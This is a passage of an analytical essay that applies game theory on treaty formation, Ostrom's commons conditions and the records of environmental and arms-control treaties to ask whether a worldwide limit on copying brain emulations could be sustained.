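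Barrett makes the same objection to grim trigger among states. In a simple pollution model that the FAO report works through, a discount factor of one half is enough to sustain cooperation among any number of countries. But after a breach, every country would gain by renegotiating and starting again, so the threat of permanent breakdown isn't believable. If punishments must be ones that the punishers would still want to carry out, the number of countries matters again. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) finds that the number that can cooperate depends on the problem, and that three countries can be too many for one problem while 200 can be few enough for another.

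### Why the treaty stops at three

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, also studied which countries would join a treaty. In the FAO report's example, ten identical countries can reduce a shared pollutant. Each unit of reduction brings every country a benefit of 10, and a country's costs rise with the square of its own reduction. Members choose the reductions that are best for them as a group, each outsider chooses what is best for itself, and any country may join or leave.

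| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | All ten countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 | 200,000 |

With four members, each cuts 160 units of pollution. If one leaves, it cuts only 40, and the other three reduce their cuts to 120 each because fewer members benefit. The member that leaves loses 2,400 from the extra pollution but saves 3,000 in costs, so it leaves. With three members, the loss and the saving are both 1,600, so nobody gains by leaving. The treaty therefore settles at three members and achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

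The remaining members do punish a country that leaves, but only by doing what suits them once it has gone. In a large treaty, one departure changes little for the others, so their response is mild. Everyone will stay only if leaving saves very little, which usually means the treaty requires little more than countries would have done alone. Barrett therefore expects large treaties to achieve the least when the potential gains from cooperation are largest. The treaty's size depends on the cost of restraint relative to its benefits, so it would still stop at three members if every cost and benefit were a hundred times larger.

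Real treaties often have far more than three members, and Harstad describes several changes to the model that allow this. One is that countries may think further ahead. If a treaty of four is unstable, a country leaving a treaty of five should expect another to follow, leaving only three members. That prospect may be enough to stop it leaving. By this reasoning, treaties of 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20 members can all be stable.

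The members can also ask less of one another. Suppose each member counts the benefits to the others at a fraction w of their full value when deciding how much to do. In Harstad's version of the model, the largest stable treaty then has 1 + 2/w members, or three if w = 1. A worldwide treaty of 190 countries needs a w of about 0.01, so each country would make only about 1% of the extra effort that would be best for all of them. It would still achieve about 63 times as much as a three-country treaty with w = 1, because it has 63 times as many members and each does the same amount. But a limit on copying that achieved 1% of the ideal restraint would leave em wages close to the cost of running an em.

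### Making it costly to stay outside

A treaty can be written to end if too few countries belong. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes several locust-control agreements that lapse if they have fewer than three members, though in at least one of them the last two may choose to continue. Under a 1911 treaty protecting fur seals in the North Pacific, if one of the four parties broke the rules and they couldn't agree on a remedy, any party could give notice, and the whole treaty would end nine months later.

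Suppose the treaty in the ten-country example holds only while all ten belong. A country that left would then get 3,800 instead of 32,600, so it would stay and get 20,000. But if one did leave, the other nine would each get 16,600 by continuing without it and only 3,800 by letting the treaty lapse. They would want to waive the rule, and a country that expected this could leave safely. The seal treaty's threat was more believable because open hunting would have resumed once a party cheated, leaving the others little to preserve.

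Restricting trade with outsiders can also change whether countries join. Suppose members and outsiders stop trading, and each broken link costs each of the two countries 1,500. With few members, joining means losing most of one's trade, so countries stay out. Once seven have joined, an eighth would get 10,600 inside and 10,100 outside, so it joins, and the last two then gain by following. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), compares this to a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others do. The remaining problem is getting the first seven to join together.

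Members would also lose trade, so they may not want to carry out this threat either. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, included a ban on trade with outsiders. Barrett thinks the ban was believable because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. Owners could likewise move their ems abroad to escape limits on copying, so members would have their own reasons to shut out foreign em labour.

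The members would need to know what to shut out, though. In 1999 Barrett thought it virtually impossible to work out how much carbon dioxide was emitted in making every traded good. The European Union has since introduced a carbon charge at its border for some goods, and slides published by EAERE (2025), an association of environmental economists, list it as a way for one bloc to push others to act. Ems could do design, legal or office work for almost any product, so tracing their labour would probably be at least as hard as tracing carbon. A holdout that soon outgrew everyone else would also need their markets less and less.

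Barrett and Harstad disagree about whether countries that join a treaty will comply with it. Barrett argues that the worst a member can plausibly do is act like an outsider, so any threat strong enough to keep it in the treaty will also stop it from cheating. Harstad thinks compliance may be harder to secure than membership, because other members can respond at once to a country that stays out but will keep making sacrifices for one that cheats in secret until they catch it. Harstad's point seems more important for ems, since a government could sign a limit and still let em owners run hidden copies.

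### What kind of good a limit would be

Shared benefits also differ in how they depend on each party's effort. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) distinguishes three cases. Cutting carbon emissions depends on total effort, because a tonne cut anywhere counts the same. A sea wall around an island depends on the weakest effort, because water comes in at the lowest stretch. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best effort, because one success protects everyone. The paper finds that voluntary contributors undersupply the benefit less in the weakest-effort case than in the total-effort case, and more in the best-effort case. Someone who neglects a stretch of sea wall gets flooded along with everyone else, whereas each country may wait for another to deflect the asteroid.

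A worldwide limit on copying is roughly a matter of total effort if owners outside the agreement can expand only slowly. The wage depends on the total number of copies, so each country that joins then keeps the wage a little higher.

If outsiders can expand quickly, a limit on copying needs nearly everyone to take part, because outsiders will replace whatever the members give up, as in the earlier example of a limit in a single country. The outcome then depends on the least restrained participant, as with the sea wall, but the incentives are much worse because an owner who breaks the limit makes a profit. Barrett's (2007) book on global public goods has a separate chapter on agreements about what states should not do, and a limit on copying is that kind of agreement.

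If one state could find and shut down illegal copies anywhere, as Bostrom's singleton might, the limit would depend on the single best effort.

Nobody would know in advance how small a holdout had to be to be harmless. In the experiment *All It Takes Is One* (2021), groups had to reach a target without knowing exactly what it was. This uncertainty was especially damaging when the lowest contribution decided the result, because the other players couldn't make up for someone who gave too little. Pledges helped even though they weren't binding, which suggests that talks among governments could help a little too.

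### Everyone, all the time

Barrett counted about 190 countries in 1999. If each of 190 complies with probability 99%, independently of the rest, the chance that all comply is 0.99^190, or about 15%. If only five matter, perhaps because nobody else can make the hardware, the chance is 0.99^5, or about 95%. To get a 90% chance that all 190 comply, each would have to be about 99.94% reliable.

Countries don't act independently, which could make full compliance more likely. If they always complied or cheated together, the chance of full compliance would be 99% however many there were. The true chance for 190 countries is probably between 15% and 99%, a range too wide to be very informative. Reducing the number of countries whose compliance matters would improve the odds more reliably than making each country slightly more trustworthy.

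Time has a similar effect. An agreement with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of lasting a century without a break. But people often restore agreements that break down. If a lapsed agreement has a 5% chance of returning each year, it will last a hundred years on average and then lapse for about twenty, so in the long run it will be in force about 100/120, or 83%, of the time.

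Whether 83% is good enough depends on how easily people can reverse the effects of a lapse. A country that raises its tariffs for twenty years can lower them again with little lasting harm. But if a copying limit lapsed, owners could add billions of ems, and restoring the old limit would mean shutting most of them down. The ems would presumably object, and they might be running the economy by then. The 37% is the better guide for changes that are this hard to undo.

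### Ostrom's conditions at world scale

Many communities have kept agreements for much longer than a century. Elinor Ostrom, whom Assadi cites on the Turkish fishers, studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight conditions that long-lasting systems tended to meet.

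| Ostrom's condition | A worldwide limit on copying |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends | States have borders, but anyone with the hardware could run copies |
| Rules suit local conditions | One limit would have to suit very different economies |
| Most users can help to change the rules | States could, but they would have to decide whether ems count as users |
| Users, or people who answer to them, watch for cheating | States could send inspectors, but owners could hide copies |
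| Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences | A fast-growing cheat could become too strong to punish |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | International courts exist but can't compel a state to obey |
| Outside governments let users organise | No higher authority exists to interfere |
| Large systems are built up from smaller ones | Clans, cities and states could each police their own members |

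The last two conditions carry over best to a worldwide agreement. The sixth and seventh show a difference, however. Many of Ostrom's villages could fall back on a country's courts and police if their own arrangements failed, but the parties to a worldwide agreement could not.

Small first penalties are almost the opposite of grim trigger. They let a village correct a careless or desperate neighbour without destroying an arrangement that everyone needs, and they are light enough for the villagers to impose. They work when a cheat gains slowly and others can still punish it. If copying made a country's economy grow by a few per cent more each year, other states could start with a small tariff and raise it, but if copying doubled the country's output every month, they would have to use their strongest penalty almost at once.

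The number of rivals may not by itself be the obstacle. The communities in Ostrom's main cases had between 50 and 15,000 members, so a group of 190 governments or a thousand clans would not be unusually large. But the villagers of Törbel could count one another's cows, and activity on a computer is easier to hide than a herd.

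## What environmental treaties have achieved

Governments have tried several times to restrain a profitable activity worldwide, often through environmental treaties. Some of these treaties are old enough to show whether countries kept their promises and whether the promises changed anything.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift high into the atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

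The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Its members tightened it as substitutes improved, and in 1992 they agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Every UN member has now joined, and the Ozone Secretariat, the office that runs the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

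The ozone layer recovers slowly because old CFCs stay in the air for decades, and weather changes the size of the hole from year to year. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The American weather and ocean agency (NOAA, 2026) reported that weather had caused greater ozone loss in 2026 but that long-term recovery was still on track.

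Substitutes made the CFC phase-out affordable. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed controls for years, then announced in 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals and went on to sell the replacements. Some electronics firms that had used CFCs to clean circuit boards found that water worked just as well.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made it costly for countries to stay out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and later could not import refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. A country that refused to join could have kept using CFCs, but it would have lost many of its customers.

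That was not enough for China and India, which had contributed little to the problem and expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerators. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since committed more than $4 billion. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline, other governments also helped pay to close its CFC factories.

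The sums were small compared with what some countries stood to gain. Around the time the Montreal Protocol was signed, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States acted alone, the agency put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion. If those figures were roughly right, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, since it would gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. Owners of ems, by contrast, would lose profit by limiting copying, whatever other owners did. CFC producers could switch to replacement gases, but em owners would have no equivalent substitute, because their profit would come from the copying itself.

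### How CFC-11 came back

In 2018 a team led by the NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the rise to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Campaigners had meanwhile visited Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 the region's emissions had returned to their earlier level.

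This was a success for a treaty with no police force. Outsiders noticed the cheating, located it and embarrassed a powerful government into stopping it. Noticing it took about six years, but the delay did limited harm because the new emissions were equal to only about 4% of the world's CFC-11 emissions in the late 1980s and did not keep multiplying. By contrast, an em economy that doubled every month would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. A hidden computer would also be harder to detect because it gives off little except heat, while CFC-11 drifts across borders to where foreign scientists can sample it.

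Members are finding it harder to agree on the next stage of monitoring. The air contains more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than would be expected from countries' reports. At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, members encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more research, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They did not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, or on measures against illegal trade.

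HFC-23 is one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of gases that includes many of the substitutes for CFCs. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they warm the planet, so in 2016 members added the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFC use. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

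Funding may become a problem. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports an expert panel's estimate that poorer countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. Governments settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The secretariat calls this adequate, although it is only 57% of the panel's lower figure.

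### Kyoto and Paris

Carbon dioxide is much harder to limit by treaty because almost every economy still depends on burning coal, oil and gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to about 5% below the 1990 level. Poorer countries, including China, accepted no limits, and the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

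A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with an extra 30% as a penalty. But no one could make it accept a target for the next period, or stop it from leaving. Canada, which was far over its limit, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw and so avoided the penalty.

Emissions in the countries with Kyoto targets fell by 22%, much more than they had promised, but the treaty caused only part of this. AirClim, a campaign group that defends Kyoto, attributes all of the European Union's cuts between 1990 and 1995, before the treaty existed, to economic collapse in the former Warsaw Pact countries that later joined the EU.

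Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, conclude that ratifying the Kyoto Protocol cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 9%. They use countries that had not yet ratified to estimate what the others would have emitted without the treaty. They find no clear effect from the Doha Amendment, which set targets for 2013 to 2020.

Their estimate is close to earlier ones of 7 to 8%, but it counts ratification by every country, including those such as China that accepted no limit. They also write that all countries ratified, although the United States did not. If ratification appears to reduce emissions even in countries without a limit, something else may be causing the reduction. Emissions can also move abroad. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2012 that countries with targets cut emissions at home by about 7%, but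 that the carbon their people consumed did not fall, because they imported more of it.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced shared limits with targets that each country sets for itself. Countries report on their targets but face no penalty for missing them. Nearly every country joined on these terms, much as Barrett's theory would predict for a treaty that demands little. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. President Trump has also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted.

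The annual climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without adopting its main political decision. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, the Third World Network's account, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. The summit did adopt other decisions, including some on finance and adaptation, and the Paris Agreement remains in force.

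A draft of the failed text, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), credits the Paris Agreement with considerable progress. It notes that some projections made before the agreement put warming above 4°C, and that current plans would limit it to about 2.6°C if countries carried them out in full. The difference is large, but cheaper solar and wind power would have produced some of it without a treaty, and countries may not carry out their plans. Fossil fuels and industry released a record of about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, by the Global Carbon Project's estimate, compared with about 23 billion in 1990.

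### A ban with three exceptions

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Before that, it had tried for decades to limit catches with quotas, but cheating had badly undermined them. Soviet fleets alone killed about 180,000 whales without reporting them.

Most members gave up little by voting for the ban. Vegetable oil and petroleum had replaced whale oil, far fewer whales were left to hunt, and most countries had already closed their whaling industries. The commission's rules also let a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting to it. Norway objected and has hunted commercially since 1993. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters, then went on killing whales under permits for scientific research. It left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its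 own waters. Iceland left, returned with a reservation and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Even so, the whaling ban has largely held. The three countries took at most about a thousand whales a year in the early 2020s, compared with more than ten thousand a year worldwide just before the vote. The exceptions have done limited damage because few people want whale meat, so Norway has no reason to catch all the whales that other countries leave alone. Owners who weren't bound by a limit on copying, however, would have a reason to make the copies that others forgo.

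### Why high compliance may mean little

Governments comply with most of the treaties they sign, and they rarely punish one another for lapses. Some scholars concluded from this that treaties need little enforcement. They attributed most violations to vague wording, weak administration or unexpected events, and argued that other countries should respond with advice and help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, object that governments choose which treaties to write. They imagine a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because orchestras that rehearse little make no more mistakes at concerts than orchestras that rehearse a lot. But an orchestra that rarely rehearses picks easier music, so the number of mistakes is weak evidence about the value of rehearsals unless she also measures how hard the pieces were.

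The equivalent for a treaty is its depth, which Downs and colleagues measure by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In the earlier example, a worldwide limit of 8,900 copies would raise the wage only from about 2 to 2.10. An owner who cheated would gain at most 0.10 an hour per extra copy, so almost everyone might comply. Under a limit of 4,000, each extra copy would bring in about 5. A forecaster could therefore learn almost nothing about the stricter limit from perfect compliance with the looser one.

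Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% is stable if each country would respond to a breach with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. At an interest rate of 5% per period, even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

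The sulphur treaty that European countries and Canada signed in Helsinki in 1985 may be the clearest real case. Its members promised to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% from the 1980 level, and together they cut them by more than half. But Isaksen (2018) reviews several statistical studies that found the treaty had no effect on those emissions, apparently because its members were cutting sulphur anyway.

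Downs and colleagues thought the Montreal Protocol was shallow too. They note that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries had ratified it, and they quote a judgement that the treaty wrote down what polluters were already prepared to do. This view fits the American cost estimates well but fits the later history less well, because they were writing in 1996, before the limits on poorer countries took effect. China was still expanding production then, and it closed its main CFC plants only in 2007, with money from the fund. Chinese foam makers also went back to CFCs, which they would not have done if giving them up had cost nothing. The treaty was probably shallow for the countries that wrote it and much deeper for those that joined later.

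Trade agreements provide some evidence that deeper commitments tend to come with stronger enforcement. Under the old world trade rules, the country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When members agreed on much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation almost automatic. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted those commitments without protection against cheating. But even strong enforcement can weaken. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since the end of 2019.

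### What the evaluations add up to

A few famous treaties may not be representative, so the lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered every quantitative evaluation they could find of treaties among more than two countries. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the ten-year project searched 11 databases, examined 24,096 records and found 224 studies. The team combined estimates from the 82 better studies and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

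Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect as groups, and some may have done harm. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and then ignore them.

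Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that showed promise was enforcement, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by more countries tended to do worse, perhaps because each added country asked for another concession. Effects also looked larger when researchers measured them from signing than from ratification, which suggests that negotiating a treaty may change behaviour more than its legal force does.

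These results support Hanson's pessimism, but they are weaker evidence about worldwide restraint than they look. To combine studies of very different outcomes, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance rather than how large it is. A large study of a small effect can therefore score higher than a small study of a large effect.

A more serious limitation is that most evaluations need a comparison group, such as the countries that did not join a treaty. When every country joins, that group doesn't exist, so the method works worst for universal treaties like the Montreal Protocol, which matter most to this question.

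The finding about enforcement has the problem that Downs and colleagues identified. Governments decide which treaties to enforce, and they may add penalties mainly where they already want the treaty to work. Enforcement might then correlate with success without causing much of it. The CFC-11 case also suggests that Poirier and Hoffman discount transparency too quickly. China stopped the cheating after outsiders exposed it, even though it faced no formal sanction. It might have behaved differently if the factories had been more valuable.

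### Shipping, plastics and the high seas

Several recent negotiations have gone badly. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft plan to charge ships for emissions above a limit. The charge would have been the first worldwide carbon price for any industry. The United States then threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the plan (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026), and in October governments voted to postpone the decision for a year.

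They met again in London in the week ending 4 December 2026 and again did not adopt the plan. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), most parties still supported it, including the EU, China and Brazil, but the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers did not. Talks in April will start from a weaker outline, which leaves the new targets blank and would let companies that miss them invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund. These companies might earn a return on those investments, and so profit from missing their targets. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned.

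In the theory of self-enforcing agreements, sanctions usually help hold a treaty together. Here one powerful country threatened sanctions to stop others from making a treaty. A state that expected to profit from ems could likewise threaten sanctions against countries that proposed a limit on copying.

Talks on a plastics treaty broke down in Geneva in August 2025, mainly over whether to limit production. Two scholars wrote in *Nature* that the collapse came from wider faults in environmental law, and proposed a global scientific body whose recommendations would bind other treaties. Briefly's *International environmental treaties cannot be reformed through rational design* carries a reply that accepts their explanation but calls their proposal "wrong-headed". The criticism seems fair, since governments that refuse to limit plastic are unlikely to accept a body that could limit it for them.

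The high seas treaty has done better so far, and came into force in January 2026 after sixty countries ratified it. Members can vote to protect areas of ocean that no country controls, but any member may object on certain grounds and opt out, and countries outside the treaty are not bound by these decisions. The treaty gives members a way to agree on limits later, but does not itself close any part of the ocean to fishing.

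### How often worldwide restraint worked

The table compares the main cases.

| Agreement | Who had to join | Cost of restraint | Substitutes | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Almost every country that made or used CFCs | Low for rich countries; a fund helped the rest | Good ones within a few years | Trade bans and payments | 99.5% phase-out |
| Kyoto Protocol | All large emitters, but many had no limit | High for deep cuts | Few at the time | A penalty that countries could escape by leaving | Perhaps 7–9% lower emissions in members; world total rose |
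| Paris Agreement | All large emitters | High but falling | Improving quickly | Publicity | Lower projected warming, record emissions |
| Whaling moratorium | A few whaling countries | Low for most | Good | Pressure from the United States | Catch down by about nine-tenths; three countries continue |
| Shipping charge | Most countries with large fleets or ports | Moderate | Cleaner fuels, still expensive | Fees for excess emissions | Not adopted |

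Plastics and the high seas bring the number of attempts to seven. A strict definition counts only cases in which almost everyone who mattered stopped the harmful activity and did not resume it. Only Montreal qualifies, and Laplace's rule turns one success in seven into (1 + 1)/(7 + 2), or about 22%. A lenient definition counts any real reduction compared with what would otherwise have happened. It adds whaling, Kyoto and, more doubtfully, Paris, which raises the estimate to 5/9, or about 56%. If the forecaster leaves out shipping, plastics and the high seas because it is too early to judge them, the estimates rise to 33% and 83%.

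These numbers are very rough. Seven well-known cases are not a random sample, and Montreal is well known partly because it succeeded. The same few powers also shaped most of the outcomes. Which rate better suits ems again depends on how fast a small holdout could grow.

Even the strict rate may be too high, because good substitutes for CFCs arrived soon after the treaty, and there may be none for copied workers. If the forecaster counts only restraint that stayed expensive for the countries that mattered, none of the seven attempts succeeded. The rule still gives 1/9, or about 11%, but that figure is above zero only because of the rule's starting assumption.

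## What arms-control treaties have achieved

A state that gives up a weapon takes a bigger risk than one that gives up a refrigerant, because a rival that keeps the weapon may use it. Arms control is therefore the closest test of whether rivals will give up something that makes them powerful. A limit on copying ems would require a similar sacrifice.

Rivals often stand to gain from arms-control agreements. If two enemies each halve their forces, neither becomes weaker relative to the other and both save money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion and find it puzzling that states have mostly armed without any agreed limits.

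### Counting battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new battleships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half-built. The United States gave up the chance to build the largest fleet in the world, which it had the money to do.

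Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, also limited the number of American, British and Japanese cruisers. Japan cheated a little by building several cruisers that were heavier than allowed, but it ended the limits openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

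The Washington treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed any, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see it. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and measuring guns.

The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. Factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army in weeks. Inspectors had checked such things in defeated Germany, and British and French officials thought the checks had worked. But Britain refused to have inspectors at home. Its stocks of some war materials had run so low that its safety depended on keeping the shortage secret, which the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French had discovered the shortage, they might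 have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend them.

### How much an inspector can safely see

Coe and Vaynman build a model of this problem. One state could arm in secret, and another watches it and rewards it for holding back. Leaving out discounting, the first state will keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a year's secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, G is what the state would gain from having the weapon compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort.

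Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 2. The right side is 6 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the watcher must detect at least 50% of secret efforts. If the weapon were worth 50 instead of 40, the watcher would have to detect 75%.

If spies and satellites can already detect enough of the efforts to cheat, the two states can make a deal without inspectors, as the naval powers did. Otherwise the state has to let inspectors in, and they will see other things too, such as where its defences are weak. Suppose inspections that detect more than 60% of efforts to cheat would also reveal so much that the watcher would do better to attack. If a deal requires detecting 50%, the two sides can agree on any level of inspection that detects between 50% and 60%. If it requires 75%, no level of inspection is both strict enough for the watcher and safe enough for the state it watches. In the model, rivals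 could always find a deal without this trade-off, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it still kept inspectors away from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the office that had hidden the weapons, which was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Tapes of Saddam's meetings with senior officials include discussions of the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The US government took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons, and invaded in 2003.

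Better-designed inspections can sometimes detect violations without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed a ban on medium-range missiles with inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that would detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the resulting INF Treaty of 1987. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

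Some scholars think that monitoring is a secondary problem. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that the first question is why adversaries would negotiate at all. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) considers meaningful arms control impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its opponents want to upset it. Coe and Vaynman answer that hostile aims would not matter if each side could immediately detect the other's cheating and respond. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) adds that states also negotiate to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still want to achieve it at the lowest cost.

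Coe and Vaynman's answer to the first objection depends on states responding to the violations they detect, and often they don't. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, complains that the United States is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. In March 1935 Germany publicly announced an army far larger than the Treaty of Versailles allowed, and nobody forced it to stop. American satellites spotted a Soviet radar in 1983 that broke a treaty on missile defences, but the Soviet Union admitted the breach only in 1989. Closer monitoring would have made little difference in either case. The trade-off also doesn't explain why Japan left the naval treaties, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to political change there. Their theory seems better at predicting which limits rivals will accept than how long those limits will last.

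### Germs without inspectors, gas with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no body to check compliance. The United States had already ended its own programme in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons made biological ones seem unnecessary.

The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its programme, breaking the ban for most of two decades. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine producer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but lacked details until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described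 the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspections would expose secret defensive research and companies' trade secrets, and would still miss cheats. Both objections could be true, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets, which is particularly severe for biological weapons.

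The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has a permanent staff of inspectors. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed all of them under inspection, with the United States finishing last, in July 2023. This was a substantial achievement, although chemical weapons were easier to give up than most weapons, since modern armies can protect their soldiers against gas and old stocks are dangerous to store.

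But some members kept or made weapons that they had not declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes, and it gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN-backed investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Russia announced that year that it had destroyed its declared stockpile, and a few months later a Russian-developed nerve agent poisoned a former spy in England. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

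*Our WMD treaties are working* argues that agreements on weapons of mass destruction have curbed their spread and use, with varying success. That is fair if success means fewer weapons and victims. Syria could kill many people with a few hidden tonnes of sarin, but unlike hidden brain emulations, the sarin would not multiply or make the country a great power.

### The bombs that nobody built

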